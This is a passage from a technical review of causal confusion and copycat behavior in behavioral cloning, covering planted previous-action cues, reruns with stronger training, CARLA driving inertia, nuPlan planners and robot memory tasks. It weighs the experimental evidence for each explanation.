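The two vocabularies can also describe the same effect. If the traffic light changed more than 10% of the time, cloning would follow the camera. The causal explanation is that the previous action would become weaker evidence about the light, and the covariate shift explanation is that the density ratio would fall below 5. Swamy and colleagues use both explanations for their lever problem.

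However, the choice of variables has practical consequences. Reweighting over full states requires knowing them well enough to compute the weights, and a recording may not contain that information. The explanations also call for different fixes. If the network is too weak, a better camera won't help much, because the image already shows the light. A larger network can help only if the camera records the light reliably.

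## Whether planted cues prove anything about natural observations

The traffic-light model was built with a misleading input, and so were the experiments that made causal misidentification well known. In those experiments, De Haan and colleagues added what they call "deliberate nuisance variables" to standard tasks "for ease of evaluation". If the failure appears only where researchers plant a cue, engineers can learn little from it about ordinary cameras and sensors.

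### What the 2019 experiments compared

De Haan and colleagues trained their experts by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and recorded the experts' demonstrations. For each task, they trained clones with the same network architecture on two versions of these demonstrations.

| Task | Observation with the cue | Observation for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCar, Hopper | The state and the previous action | The state and random noise |
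| Pong, Enduro, UpNDown | Two consecutive frames with a digit showing the previous action | The same frames without the digit |

The Atari comparison is less tightly controlled than the other one. A random digit would have matched the noise used there, but the comparison images had no digit. The comparison clones also had some evidence of the previous action, because they saw two consecutive frames.

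Over five runs of each test, the clones with the cue needed many more demonstrations to match the comparison clones' rewards, if they ever did. All the clones had almost no error on held-out demonstrations, so the held-out error did not reveal the problem. In Pong, the clone that saw the digit had a lower held-out loss than the one that didn't, yet it earned less reward. The network evidently used the digit to predict the expert's actions, so it is unlikely that the digit did harm merely by cluttering the picture.

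### Reruns with more optimization

Spencer and colleagues suspected that weak training explained much of this. They recorded 25 expert trajectories for each task and trained clones with and without the previous action as an extra input, using seven random seeds. For three simple control tasks, they trained a small network for 100,000 steps. For four robot tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, they trained a network with two layers of 512 units for 20 million steps.

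| Task | Expert | Clone without the previous action | Clone with the previous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 ± 0 | 500 ± 0 | 500 ± 0 |
| Acrobot | −71.7 ± 11.5 | −78.4 ± 14.2 | −80.0 ± 18.0 |
| MountainCar | −99.6 ± 10.9 | −107.8 ± 16.4 | −105.4 ± 16.6 |
| Reacher | −4.4 ± 1.3 | −4.9 ± 2.4 | −4.5 ± 1.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 4515 ± 111 | 4388 ± 495 | 4338 ± 792 |
| Ant | 4186 ± 1081 | 3353 ± 1801 | 2919 ± 1968 |
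| Walker2d | 5496 ± 89 | 5349 ± 634 | 4451 ± 1491 |

MountainCar is the only task here that de Haan and colleagues also tested with the previous action, and in the rerun the cue did no harm. In HalfCheetah, the cue lowered the average by 50 points. That is less than the difference between the two averages (4,388 and 4,605) that Spencer and colleagues report for the same kind of clone without the cue. Careful optimization therefore removes much of the effect.

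The results for Ant and Walker2d are less reassuring. With the previous action included, the average was 13% lower in Ant and 17% lower in Walker2d, where the spread also more than doubled. A few runs getting stuck repeating an action could widen the spread, but so could other faults. If the spreads are standard deviations across seeds, the gap is about one and a half standard errors in Walker2d and less than half of one in Ant. These results are too noisy to establish that the cue did harm or to rule out a sizable effect.

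The reruns also leave out much of the original evidence, including the Atari games and the images. Spencer and colleagues report a good score for plain cloning on Hopper (3,258, against the expert's 3,554), but none for a Hopper clone that sees its previous action. They also used only one dataset size per task, whereas the 2019 claim was partly about how many demonstrations a clone needs. A cue that is harmless with 25 trajectories might still hurt a clone trained on five.

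Their criticism of the benchmarks goes beyond planted cues. They call the standard tasks "too easy" because plain cloning beats more elaborate methods in many researchers' own published comparisons. They want all researchers to use the same expert or demonstrations, and to measure how often the learner's action differs from the expert's in the states the learner reaches. They also want adjustable difficulty, with a learner that can't represent the expert but an expert that has covered enough states. They would compare new methods with carefully tuned cloning and DAgger instead of with a random policy and the expert.

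Their proposed measure would not suit every task. De Haan and colleagues found that agreement with the expert predicted reward poorly in Atari. But with the measure, researchers could much more easily tell whether a new method fixes a real failure or merely improves on a badly trained clone.

### Copying from observation histories

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, by Wen, Lin and colleagues, tests clones without adding an action to their input. It uses six MuJoCo tasks in which the expert sees the full state but the learner sees only joint positions. The learner can work out the velocities it needs from two consecutive observations. Because the previous action helped move the joints, the learner can also infer roughly what that action was from the same observations, and this information is misleading.

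Wen, Lin and colleagues expect a policy to copy its own past actions when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the history makes past actions easy to recover. To measure copying, they ran each trained policy and then trained a small second network to predict each action from the previous nine. A low error means that the policy's actions can be predicted accurately from its earlier ones.

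The clones' actions were more predictable than the expert's in all six tasks. In Hopper, the prediction error was 0.0011 for the clone and 0.0086 for the expert, and in Humanoid it was 0.018 for the clone and 0.693 for the expert. Across the tasks, the more predictable a clone's actions were relative to the expert's, the smaller the share of the expert's reward it tended to earn. One Walker2d clone fell because it kept its right knee extended instead of bending it. Some HalfCheetah clones never started to move.

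This measure can't fully separate copying from its consequences. A robot that has fallen over or never started may produce predictable actions regardless of why it failed. The correlation with reward is also based on only six tasks.

A stronger test is to remove the suspect information and see whether the policy improves. In one remedy, an encoder network compresses the history into a list of numbers, e_t, from which a second network predicts the expert's action. A third network, the adversary, is trained to recover the previous action from e_t, while the encoder is trained to prevent that recovery.

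Removing everything about the previous action would go too far, because it has so much in common with the correct next one. Wen, Lin and colleagues therefore also give the adversary the expert's current action, a_t. In effect, the encoder then maximizes

H(a_(t−1) | e_t, a_t),

which is the uncertainty about the previous action that remains once e_t and a_t are known. The encoder has no reason to discard information that the two actions share, since the adversary already has it. The full method adds an information bottleneck, which puts noise into e_t and penalizes the encoder for every bit it passes on.

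In Hopper, the adversary worked as intended. A new network given the current action and the plain clone's internal features could recover the previous action with an error of 0.0004. When it was given the adversarially trained clone's features instead, the error was 0.0060, no better than the 0.0050 it got from the current action alone.

The table shows the average reward for each kind of policy.

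| Task | Clone, one observation | Clone, two observations | Bottleneck without adversary | Full method | DAgger, 1,000 queries | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1300 | 1750 | 2030 | 2150 | 2240 | 2348 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1260 | 1250 | 1270 | 1336 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 962 | 1296 | 2170 | 2428 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 473 | 1086 | 1120 | 1780 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −70 | −54 | −15 | −10 |
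| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 638 | 671 | 812 (500,000 queries) | 4963 |

Adding a second observation raised the plain clone's reward in five of the six tasks. In Humanoid, the reward fell by 22 points, well within the variation between runs. De Haan and colleagues call worse performance with more information a "give-away symptom" of causal misidentification, and by that test these tasks show little sign of it.

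But the second observation also supplied the velocities, and this benefit could hide the harm from copying. The full method gives a fairer comparison because it uses the same two observations and discards part of their information. In Walker2d, adding the second observation to the plain clone cut the held-out loss from 0.0410 to 0.0136. The full method had a higher loss, 0.0229, but earned more than twice the plain clone's reward. Here the policy that predicted the expert less accurately performed better, with a cue that occurred naturally in the observations.

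The experimenters still chose conditions that favor copying. They hid the velocities, and they let the policy choose a new action at every step of the simulation, which makes successive actions more alike. For Ant, HalfCheetah and Reacher, they recorded only 1,000 steps of demonstration. They trained for 300,000 steps, far fewer than the 20 million Spencer and colleagues used for their robots. Spencer and colleagues didn't test partially observed tasks, so we can't tell from their reruns how much of the copying would remain after longer training.

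Spencer and colleagues count the version without an adversary as plain cloning and say it earns about as much reward as DAgger in many of the tasks. When DAgger gets 1,000 queries, this is true in Ant and HalfCheetah, but in Walker2d and Hopper the version without an adversary earned less than half as much. The claim is more accurate when DAgger gets only 100 queries, after which it earned 2,090 in Ant, 1,080 in HalfCheetah and 701 in Walker2d.

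The bottleneck limits what the encoder can pass on, so the improvement also doesn't come from a more powerful network. Wen, Lin and colleagues believe the bottleneck helps by discarding nuisance information. Both sides can therefore cite the result, because a change of model class improved the clone and may have done so by removing the misleading input.

The mask search had worked on planted cues, but it scored below the plain clone with two observations in all four of these tasks where Wen, Lin and colleagues could run it. They attribute this to its need for disentangled inputs. They have also found no significant improvement yet from their own method in experiments with images.

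### Atari with and without the digit

Park, Seo and colleagues (2021), in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, ran a much broader test with images. They trained clones on 27 Atari games, with and without the planted digit. Each clone saw one frame at a time and had 20 or 50 demonstrations per game, taken from the end of another program's training. They scaled scores so that 0% is random play and 100% is a human player's score.

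They also tested their own remedy, OREO. It first trains a network to give the same code to similar-looking parts of an image, such as the paddles in Pong. While the policy learns, OREO picks codes at random and hides every part of the image that has them, so the policy can't depend on any single object.

| Score over 27 games | With the digit | Without the digit |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning, mean | 73.2% | 82.0% |
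| Plain cloning, median | 44.1% | 46.7% |
| OREO, mean | 105.6% | 114.9% |
| OREO, median | 51.2% | 53.6% |

The digit did some harm on average. It lowered the plain clone's score in 18 games, raised it in eight and left it unchanged in one. If the digit had no effect, a split at least this uneven among the 26 games where the score changed would occur about 8% of the time.

Results on the three games from the 2019 paper give little support to the idea that a planted cue harms a clone. Adding a digit that shows the previous action lowered the score in Pong only from 3.7 to 3.2, and scores were slightly higher with the digit in Enduro (241 against 226) and UpNDown (4,221 against 3,782). This wasn't an exact replication, because de Haan and colleagues used two frames and different experts, but the planted digit evidently doesn't ruin a clone in every setting.

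OREO raised the mean score by about 32 percentage points with the digit and 33 without it, so nearly all of its benefit must come from something other than suppressing the digit. Park and colleagues conclude that causal confusion also occurs in the original games. The scores alone can't distinguish this explanation from the possibility that hiding objects at random helps a network learn from a small dataset, whether or not a nuisance variable is misleading it.

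Their experiment with the scoreboard in Pong is more direct. Clones trained with the scores visible played badly whether or not the scores were visible during play. Clones trained with the scores masked played well in both conditions. The scoreboard belongs to the original game, so this is a natural version of the masked dashboard in the brake-light example. The experiment covers only one game, with four runs per condition.

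Park and colleagues also gave the clones a longer history. In eight games with the digit on the screen, going from one frame to four lowered the plain clone's mean score from 70.8% to 62.3%. Scores fell in six of the eight games, even though the earlier frames show how objects are moving. In Pong, where the direction of the ball matters, the score rose from 3.2 to 4.8. The digit was present throughout, so these results don't show what longer histories do in the unmarked games.

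### What a controlled test can establish

One can defend a planted cue as a controlled test, like a medical study that gives volunteers a known dose of a virus to find out whether it causes a disease and whether a treatment works. The experimenters know which input is the nuisance variable, can change it without changing anything else, and can check whether a remedy removed the right input. De Haan and colleagues could confirm that their search had kept the true causes only because they knew what they had added. Park and colleagues had no such knowledge of the inputs in the original games, which is one reason OREO's success there is hard to interpret.

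*Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) uses a planted cue to study a problem that had occurred by accident. Its tasks require a policy to remember something that the observation is supposed to hide. Tests revealed three flaws that could leak this information, including a camera frame captured one step late and a resting pose that depended on an object's mass. The researchers then planted a leak of known size by shifting the reported height of the object in the robot's hand up or down according to where the object belonged.

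With a shift of 8 millimeters, the policy had a lower held-out error and succeeded more often. The leak was a planted cue that predicted the expert's action, yet it improved deployed performance. Its meaning did not depend on what the policy had just done, so it stayed reliable once the policy was in control. A planted record of the previous action does become unreliable then, which is why experiments like those from 2019 can produce the failure.

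The reply to this defense is that a controlled test shows that the failure can happen, but not how often it does. A digit on the screen shows the previous action without error and in a form that a network can easily read, while natural traces of the action are often fainter. In the traffic-light model, copying gave the lowest held-out error only because the previous action predicted the light better than the camera did. Planting a strong cue settles that comparison in advance, so estimating how often the failure occurs requires measuring it in tasks that weren't chosen to produce it.

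A planted cue can also make the remedy look easier than it is. Experimenters can delete the digit to restore a clean image, but natural observations may contain the same information in several places. *Aero-VPA* (2026), a paper on drone flight, describes a policy that copied its last velocity command and, when that command was withheld, relied on the measured velocity instead.

Spencer and colleagues ask for benchmarks that reproduce the difficulties of real control problems, and they object to "contriving ways to handicap" plain cloning. They also warn that hiding too much from the learner can make a task impossible even for DAgger. Five years later, in 2026, Tagor and colleagues still added the difficulty themselves, building their confounded mazes by putting hidden disturbances such as wind into OGBench, an existing set of simulated tasks. They designed the disturbances to resemble real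 ones, but a clone's success or failure in the mazes can't show how often real robots meet such disturbances.

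## What driving systems show

Researchers have reported severe copying more often in driving than in any other setting, according to *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*. A car's speed, past positions and recent camera frames are ordinary inputs that all reveal something about what the driver has just done, so nobody has to add a cue.

However, the same driving failure can have different causes. A car may leave its lane because it repeated its last steering command, or because a small error brought it to a view of the road that the expert never recorded. Researchers measure deployed performance with closed-loop tests, on a road or in an interactive simulator, and held-out error with open-loop tests on recorded drives.

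### Early reports and a car on real roads

Muller and colleagues (2006) trained a network to steer an off-road robot around obstacles, and Spencer and colleagues credit them with first noting how strongly one steering action predicts the next. Spencer and colleagues also cite Kuefler and colleagues (2017) for cars that keep braking once they start. Both accounts of the failure predict this symptom.

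In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a policy on about 26 million examples from 60 days of human driving and eventually used it to drive a real car. The network receives a top-down drawing of the scene, with a trail of points marking the car's positions over the past eight seconds. It plans a path, which a separate controller follows.

Bansal and colleagues warn that a network can "cheat" by extrapolating the trail of the car's past positions. It might learn to stop at a stop sign only if the trail shows the car already slowing down, and then it would never stop when driving on its own. To discourage this, they kept only the current position in the trail for half of the training examples.

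De Haan and colleagues cite the work of Bansal and colleagues as a case in which more information made a clone worse. But Bansal and colleagues say only that the stop-sign failure may happen. They trained all five of the policies they tested with the dropout, so their experiments don't measure how much harm the full trail of past positions does.

The simplest of the five policies was a plain clone trained with the dropout. In closed-loop simulation it followed lanes and stopped for signs and red lights. But it recovered in none of the 20 trials in which it started off-center or at the wrong angle on the approach to a curve. Bansal and colleagues then added artificial drives in which the car starts and ends on its recorded path but in the middle is up to half a meter out of place and up to 60 degrees off its heading. Every policy trained on these drives recovered in at least half of the trials,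 and two of them recovered in all 20.

The comparison doesn't cleanly separate drift from copying. The dropout had already discouraged copying, which makes this look like ordinary drift, but it leaves the trail in half of the training examples, and the trail is always present when the policy drives. Moving the car in the artificial drives also bends the trail, so a network that extrapolates it would continue off the road. These drives therefore train the policy against both copying and drift.

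The final policy was trained with additional losses that penalized collisions and leaving the road. On 10,000 recorded examples, it predicted the human driver's path less accurately than the plain clone did, yet it drove far better. Both policies had the same inputs, so an extra input can't explain why the plain clone predicted better but drove worse. The same was true in Simchowitz and colleagues' simulations.

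Bansal and colleagues also tested what the final policy responded to. They simulated 20 scenes with and without a stop sign, and 20 with and without other vehicles, and the policy behaved correctly in all of them. They report no test that keeps the sign and changes the trail, which would have measured the policy's reliance on history. Their road evidence is videos of the car handling stop signs and turns, with no count of failures.

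### Past positions in Grand Theft Auto V

Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019), in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, varied the history given to the policy. They ran closed-loop tests in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, where the game's own navigation system was the expert and supplied 2.5 million training frames. The policy received the view from the windshield and an overhead drawing of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. Some versions of the drawing also showed the car's past positions or a coarse road map. The drawing either turned with the car or kept north at the top.

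| Added to the drawing | Orientation | Perplexity on held-out data | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Turns with the car | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |
| Nothing | North up | 0.969 | 235.85 | 1.70 | 2.46 |
| Map | Turns with the car | 1.010 | 218.94 | 2.99 | 4.12 |
| Map | North up | 0.975 | 213.79 | 1.92 | 3.46 |
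| Past positions | Turns with the car | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Past positions | North up | 0.853 | 96.70 | 2.56 | 6.60 |

Past positions improved prediction but harmed driving in both orientations, including the one that de Haan and colleagues did not reprint, and collisions roughly doubled or rose even more. Wang and colleagues write that the map had the same mixed effect, but in their results prediction was slightly worse with the map, and driving was worse too. Only past positions, which record the car's own behavior, produced the combination of better prediction and worse driving that started the dispute.

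Wang and colleagues blame behavioral cloning for overfitting to the expert's data, but this can't be overfitting in the usual sense, because the held-out error fell. De Haan and colleagues call the results "strong evidence for the prevalence of causal misidentification" in realistic settings, though one simulator with eight test locations is little evidence of prevalence. The comparison does show that the past positions caused the harm, since the architecture and the demonstrations stayed the same, but it doesn't show how. The network may have extrapolated the drawn trail of past positions, or it may have reacted badly when a mistake produced a crooked trail unlike any in the recordings. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to change the trail without changing the car's position.

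### Cars that stay stopped

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes a more specific symptom in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The cloned policy received one camera image, the car's speed and a route command such as "turn left". In the training recordings, a car that is stationary, for example at a red light, nearly always remains stationary a moment later. The policy learned to associate low speed with no acceleration, so after stopping it sometimes never started again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem.

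They count an episode as lost to inertia if the car stands still, without using the throttle, for at least eight seconds before time runs out. Their plots show that the share of such episodes rises with the amount of training data. The nearest figures in their tables are for timeouts, which include episodes where the car never restarted. The next table gives results for streets without other cars or pedestrians, after training on 10 or 100 hours of driving.

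| Test conditions | Success, 10 hours | Success, 100 hours | Timeouts, 10 hours | Timeouts, 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 97.3% | 96.3% | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| New weather | 98.7% | 98.7% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| New town | 66.0% | 72.3% | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| New town and new weather | 90.7% | 55.3% | 4.0% | 42.0% |

Timeouts rose steeply only where both the town and the weather were new, from 6% to 28% in regular traffic. In the new town and weather, the policy trained on 100 hours also drove through 78% of traffic lights on red, compared with 64% after 10 hours, so greater caution alone doesn't explain the timeouts.

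The failure of more recordings to help doesn't rule out a shortage of data, because all 100 hours came from one town and four kinds of weather. Codevilla and colleagues say that the variety of the recordings grew more slowly than their length. Spencer and colleagues' consistency argument assumes full support, which recordings from one town don't provide for another. A plausible explanation is that the network recognizes a green light or a clear road less reliably in unfamiliar surroundings and relies more on the speed reading, which has the same meaning everywhere.

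De Haan and colleagues and Codevilla and colleagues both treat the inertia problem as causal confusion. Strictly, though, speed isn't a nuisance variable here, because the expert is a program that needs its speed as an input to hold 35 km/h on straight roads and slow to about 15 km/h in turns. As in the yellow-light example, the clone may give too much weight to an input that the expert does use. The inertia problem is therefore better evidence for the feedback account than for the original definition of causal misidentification.

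The data also contain few examples of a stuck car recovering. To counter drift, Codevilla and colleagues disturbed the expert's steering and recorded how the expert returned to its path. These recordings teach a clone to correct its position in the lane, but not to drive away after stopping for no reason, because the expert never does that. Bansal and colleagues partly avoided the problem by removing segments in which the car stood still for a long time.

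As a remedy, Codevilla and colleagues keep speed as an input but also train the network to predict it from the image, to help the network pick up visible reasons for driving fast or slowly, such as free space ahead. In the new town and weather, success rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though some cars still got stuck.

Two policies that differed only in their random training seeds also failed in different ways. One collided with other vehicles more often, while the other tended to stop without a hazard and run out of time. Neither a causal graph nor a density ratio for the expert's data explains that difference. The difference is also a reason for caution about the 42% figure, which is an average over three runs of the benchmark.

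### History with and without a speedometer

*Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* tested the effect of past frames in the same simulator, in the hardest traffic. Cloned policies saw either the current frame alone or the current frame and the six before it. In a second round, no policy received the car's speed. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes, with the spread across repeated training runs.

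| Policy | Speed given | Speed withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Current frame only | 42.7 ± 8.7 | 9.2 ± 2.4 |
| With six past frames | 33.0 ± 4.2 | 25.7 ± 1.0 |
| Past frames, with dropout | 34.0 ± 2.6 | 25.3 ± 5.4 |
| Past frames, with DAgger (120,000 queries) | 35.2 ± 3.1 | 28.3 ± 3.5 |
| Past frames, with extra weight on changepoints | 43.4 ± 0.8 | 36.8 ± 5.8 |

When the policy was given the speed, adding past frames lowered success by almost ten points. If the spreads are standard deviations over three trained policies, that gap is about 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive but not firm. Without the speed, past frames nearly tripled success. The researchers explain that speed is the main thing a single image lacks in this benchmark. Once the policy has it, the older frames add little except clues to its recent actions.

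Checking only whether more information worsens performance would therefore reveal the failure in one column and miss it in the other. Changepoint weighting improved the history-conditioned policy in both columns, by about 10 and 11 points, so the policy was using its history badly even where the history helped. With the speed given, weighting raised the success rate only to that of the policy without past frames.

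Dropout on past frames, modeled on *ChauffeurNet*, made almost no difference. Bansal and colleagues' experiments lack this comparison, although they erased a trail of positions rather than camera images.

On held-out data, with the speed given, the policy with past frames predicted the expert better than the single-frame policy on ordinary frames but worse at changepoints, such as the moment when a light turns green. Drift can't explain this, because the expert was driving in those recordings. The rarity of changepoints can't explain it alone either, because the single-frame policy trained on the same few. Spencer and colleagues describe this uneven concentration of error, and de Haan and colleagues would expect it of a clone that follows its past actions.

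The researchers found the changepoints by training a small network to predict the expert's next action from previous actions alone, then looking for frames where it made large errors. They argue that cloning favors copying whenever the share of changepoints in the data is lower than the error rate of the best-driving policy the network can learn. In the traffic-light model, those figures were 5% and 10%. Very large weights introduced a new problem, as the car sometimes failed to follow its lane.

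DAgger's small benefit is surprising because expert labels on the learner's own states should help under all three readings of the traffic-light example. The small amount of new data may explain it. One hundred hours at ten steps a second is 3.6 million steps, so 120,000 queries add only about 3%. In the traffic-light model, adding that proportion of the copier's steps would raise the share of frames where the previous action is wrong from 5% to about 6.5%, but the next policy doesn't stop copying until that share reaches 10%.

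The expert, which is a program, also labeled the states that each policy reached. Spencer and colleagues want benchmarks to include this measurement. Changepoint weighting reduced the history-conditioned policy's error on its own states from 0.11 to 0.07 when the policy was given the speed, and from 0.40 to 0.16 when it was not. The improvement could come from less copying, from less drift, or from one leading to the other.

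### Freezing the past

*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* comes closest to isolating reliance on history. The researchers again used CARLA and withheld the speed. Their network has two parts:

1. A memory network takes the past and current frames and predicts the change in the expert's action, r_t = a_t − a_(t−1).
2. A policy network takes the current frame and the memory network's internal features, m_t, and predicts the action a_t.

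The policy network's prediction errors don't alter the memory network, so training the policy can't turn the memory into a record of past actions.

The reason for predicting the change is that the memory should carry information about the current action beyond what the previous action already gives. The researchers write this quantity as I(m_t; a_t | a_(t−1)) and show that

I(m_t; a_t | a_(t−1)) ≥ H(r_t | a_(t−1)) − H(r_t | m_t),

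where H is the uncertainty that remains about the change. Once a_(t−1) is known, knowing the change is equivalent to knowing the action, which is why r_t can take the place of a_t. The first term on the right doesn't depend on the network. The better the memory predicts the change, the smaller the second term and the higher the guaranteed minimum. The bound doesn't guarantee that the memory contains nothing about the previous action.

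The next table gives successful episodes in the training town and weather, from 25 routes in each of four kinds of weather.

| Policy | Regular traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Current frame only | 37.6 | 13.1 |
| With past frames | 67.1 | 34.1 |
| Past frames, with an adversary against the previous action | 58.0 | 31.2 |
| Past frames, with DAgger (150,000 queries) | 69.7 | 42.7 |
| Past frames, with extra weight on changepoints | 74.4 | 41.9 |
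| Past frames, through the memory network | 78.1 | 52.0 |

The history-conditioned clone beat the single-frame clone by a wide margin, but the researchers report that in many of its failures the car stopped for an obstacle and never restarted. It had 34.1 successes in dense traffic, while the same kind of policy had 25.7 in the keyframe experiments. The eight-point gap between the two groups' versions of this baseline is nearly as large as some of the improvements either group reports.

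To test for copying directly, the researchers took recorded frames in which the car was moving and the policy's output was to keep going. They replaced every past frame with a copy of the current one, so the car appeared to have been standing still. The plain history-conditioned clone switched to stopping in 40.9% of these cases, although the researchers say nothing in the scenes required a stop. The figure was 23.0% with changepoint weighting and 16.2% with the memory network.

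No policy was driving during this test, so none could have drifted, which makes the test an improvement on the comparisons in Grand Theft Auto V. But freezing the frames removes more than information about the previous action. Because speed is withheld, the policy can infer it only from the frames, which also show how other vehicles move. The test therefore measures reliance on history in general.

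The 40.9% result with frozen frames is consistent with both main accounts. In the recordings, a stationary car with a clear road ahead is rare because the expert drives off at once. Defenders of the covariate-shift account can therefore attribute the clone's failure to a lack of examples like those the frozen frames simulate. Defenders of the causal account can instead attribute it to the clone responding to apparent stillness where the expert would respond to the road.

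Another of the researchers' experiments weakens their explanation. When they trained the memory network to predict the previous action itself, the full system still completed 47.0 episodes in dense traffic. If access to the previous action were the whole problem, this version should have done no better than the plain clone, which completed 34.1. The system therefore kept about 13 of its 18 extra successes even when its memory was trained to hold the information it was meant to exclude. The separate path for the current frame may account for much of the gain.

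### Planners built on recorded traffic

Later work moved toward recordings of real traffic. nuPlan combines a large collection of these with a closed-loop simulator, in which a planner proposes the car's path. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) reports that on nuPlan, better prediction of the human driver's path often makes planning worse, and vice versa. In one scene, a rule-based planner that keeps to the lane's centerline scores badly in open loop because the human took a different path. A learned planner extrapolates its own errors after half a second of simulation and eventually leaves the road. These errors could come from copying or from ordinary drift, and we can't tell which from this scene.

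Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, studied which inputs a nuPlan planner needs and which ways of altering training data reduce compounding errors. According to *CarPLAN* (2026), their planner, PlanTF, uses only the car's present state and randomly hides parts of that state during training so that it doesn't rely on particular measurements of the car's motion. Cheng and colleagues report that PlanTF performs about as well as leading planners with hand-written rules, so a clone can evidently drive well in this simulator without its own history. But PlanTF combines remedies for copying and for drift, so its overall success doesn't show which problem mattered more.

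*CarPLAN* also describes PLUTO, a planner trained on scenes altered so that the vehicle ahead disappears or the traffic light changes color. These alterations change the causes of the expert's action, whereas hiding the car's state withholds a suspected nuisance variable.

Removing history hurts performance in some systems. *GAD* (2024), which describes a driving system that works without detailed maps, reports that the car's history improved the open-loop score, while a target speed was the key to success in closed loop. This resembles the earlier results, but the version without history failed in a turning scene, so the history must have carried useful information there.

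*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reports that a planner can reach state-of-the-art open-loop scores on nuScenes using only ego status, meaning the car's own motion, with no view of the road. Researchers commonly use nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, to score end-to-end systems, which plan a path from sensor data. The paper attributes the result partly to imbalance in the dataset. The result shows that a system with cameras could get an excellent score while ignoring them, and that nobody could tell from the score. Because no car drove in these tests, they can't show that any policy fails through copying.

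Shortcuts in driving don't always involve the past, and some help. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, found two in nearly all the leading systems on CARLA. One is a strong tendency to steer toward target points, which are locations on the planned route. The other is a tendency to slow down because the network averages several possible future paths. Jaeger and colleagues credit the first with helping cars return to their lane. On the feedback account, such a shortcut can help because a car that has drifted sideways still receives a correct target point, while its record of past positions now includes the drift.

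None of these results measures how often deployed vehicles fail. The timeouts in CARLA and the 40.9% in the frozen-frame test depend on the towns, weather and inputs the researchers chose. Estimating a rate would require failure records from cars whose inputs are known, and replays that change the speed or history to see whether the policy's decision changes.

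## What robot manipulation and flight show

Research on robot arms has for years given mixed results on whether history helps policies. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), Mandlekar and colleagues found that cloned policies often did better with a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps. Diffusion Policy (2023), which refines random noise into a sequence of actions, became a leading method while using only the last frame or two. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025), Torne, Tang and colleagues cite it among the work in which image-based policies got worse with more history, and say that many later systems left history out.

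Some tasks can't be done without information from earlier steps. A robot that has to put exactly two spoonfuls of sugar in a cup of coffee can't tell from the current image how many it has already added.

### Three tasks that need memory

Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, built three simulated tasks of this kind:

- The robot puts two lemons in a bowl, where they become invisible, and then presses a button.
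- The robot types 1112134 on buttons that change places in every episode.
- The robot types a given four-digit code that contains a repeated digit.

The researchers compared a policy that sees only the current observation, a policy that also sees four or five evenly spaced past frames (plain history), and an oracle that is told how far the task has progressed. All three predict chunks, or sequences of future actions. The plain-history policy performed much worse than the oracle, but its performance didn't collapse, although earlier papers had led the researchers to expect that it would.

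They put this partly down to the length of the chunks. To find out what a policy had learned in the seven-digit task, they trained a classifier to read the number of buttons pressed so far from the policy's internal features. With chunks of 10 actions, the classifier's error was 7.2 times as high on the policy's own runs as on expert recordings. With chunks of 50, it was 2.9 times as high. (A caption in the paper calls these figures decreases, but a 2.9-fold decrease in accuracy would leave at most 35%, and the researchers report 86% for the plain-history policy.)

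Shorter chunks greatly reduced the success of the history-conditioned policy but hardly affected the oracle. A policy trained to predict 50 actions but carrying out only 10 before predicting again still did much better than one trained to predict only 10. The benefit of longer chunks therefore comes largely from what the network learns, not only from making fewer decisions. The classifier result is harder to interpret because a policy that performs badly also produces more unusual runs, which makes the test of its features harder.

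### A correct training signal that made things worse

Mark and colleagues next tried adding a training loss that made the image encoder predict the number of buttons pressed, which a policy must know to choose the next digit.

The extra loss raised accuracy on held-out expert recordings. On the policy's own runs, accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, close to the 14% expected from guessing among seven values. The task score fell from 55.5% to 19.0%.

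The score is the share of digits entered correctly. Four of the seven digits are 1, so a robot that pressed only 1 would score 57%. The score of 55.5% is therefore weak evidence that plain history works well in this task. The state accuracy of 86% is better evidence, and its fall to 18% is the more informative result.

Mark and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is coverage, or how many of the possible histories the demonstrations include. If one frame can look ten noticeably different ways, the current frame and four past ones allow 100,000 combinations, most of which never appear in near-expert demonstrations. For example, a recording may not include a missed button or a failed grasp, though the robot will make both mistakes.

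Their own remedy, Big Picture Policies (BPP), shortens the history to a few keyframes. On the real robot, a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, checks once a second whether an event such as the gripper picking up a mug has just happened. The policy receives the current image and the frames in which such events began. Several failed grasps in a row add no keyframes, so the policy's input stays close to its training data.

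### Coverage and spurious correlation

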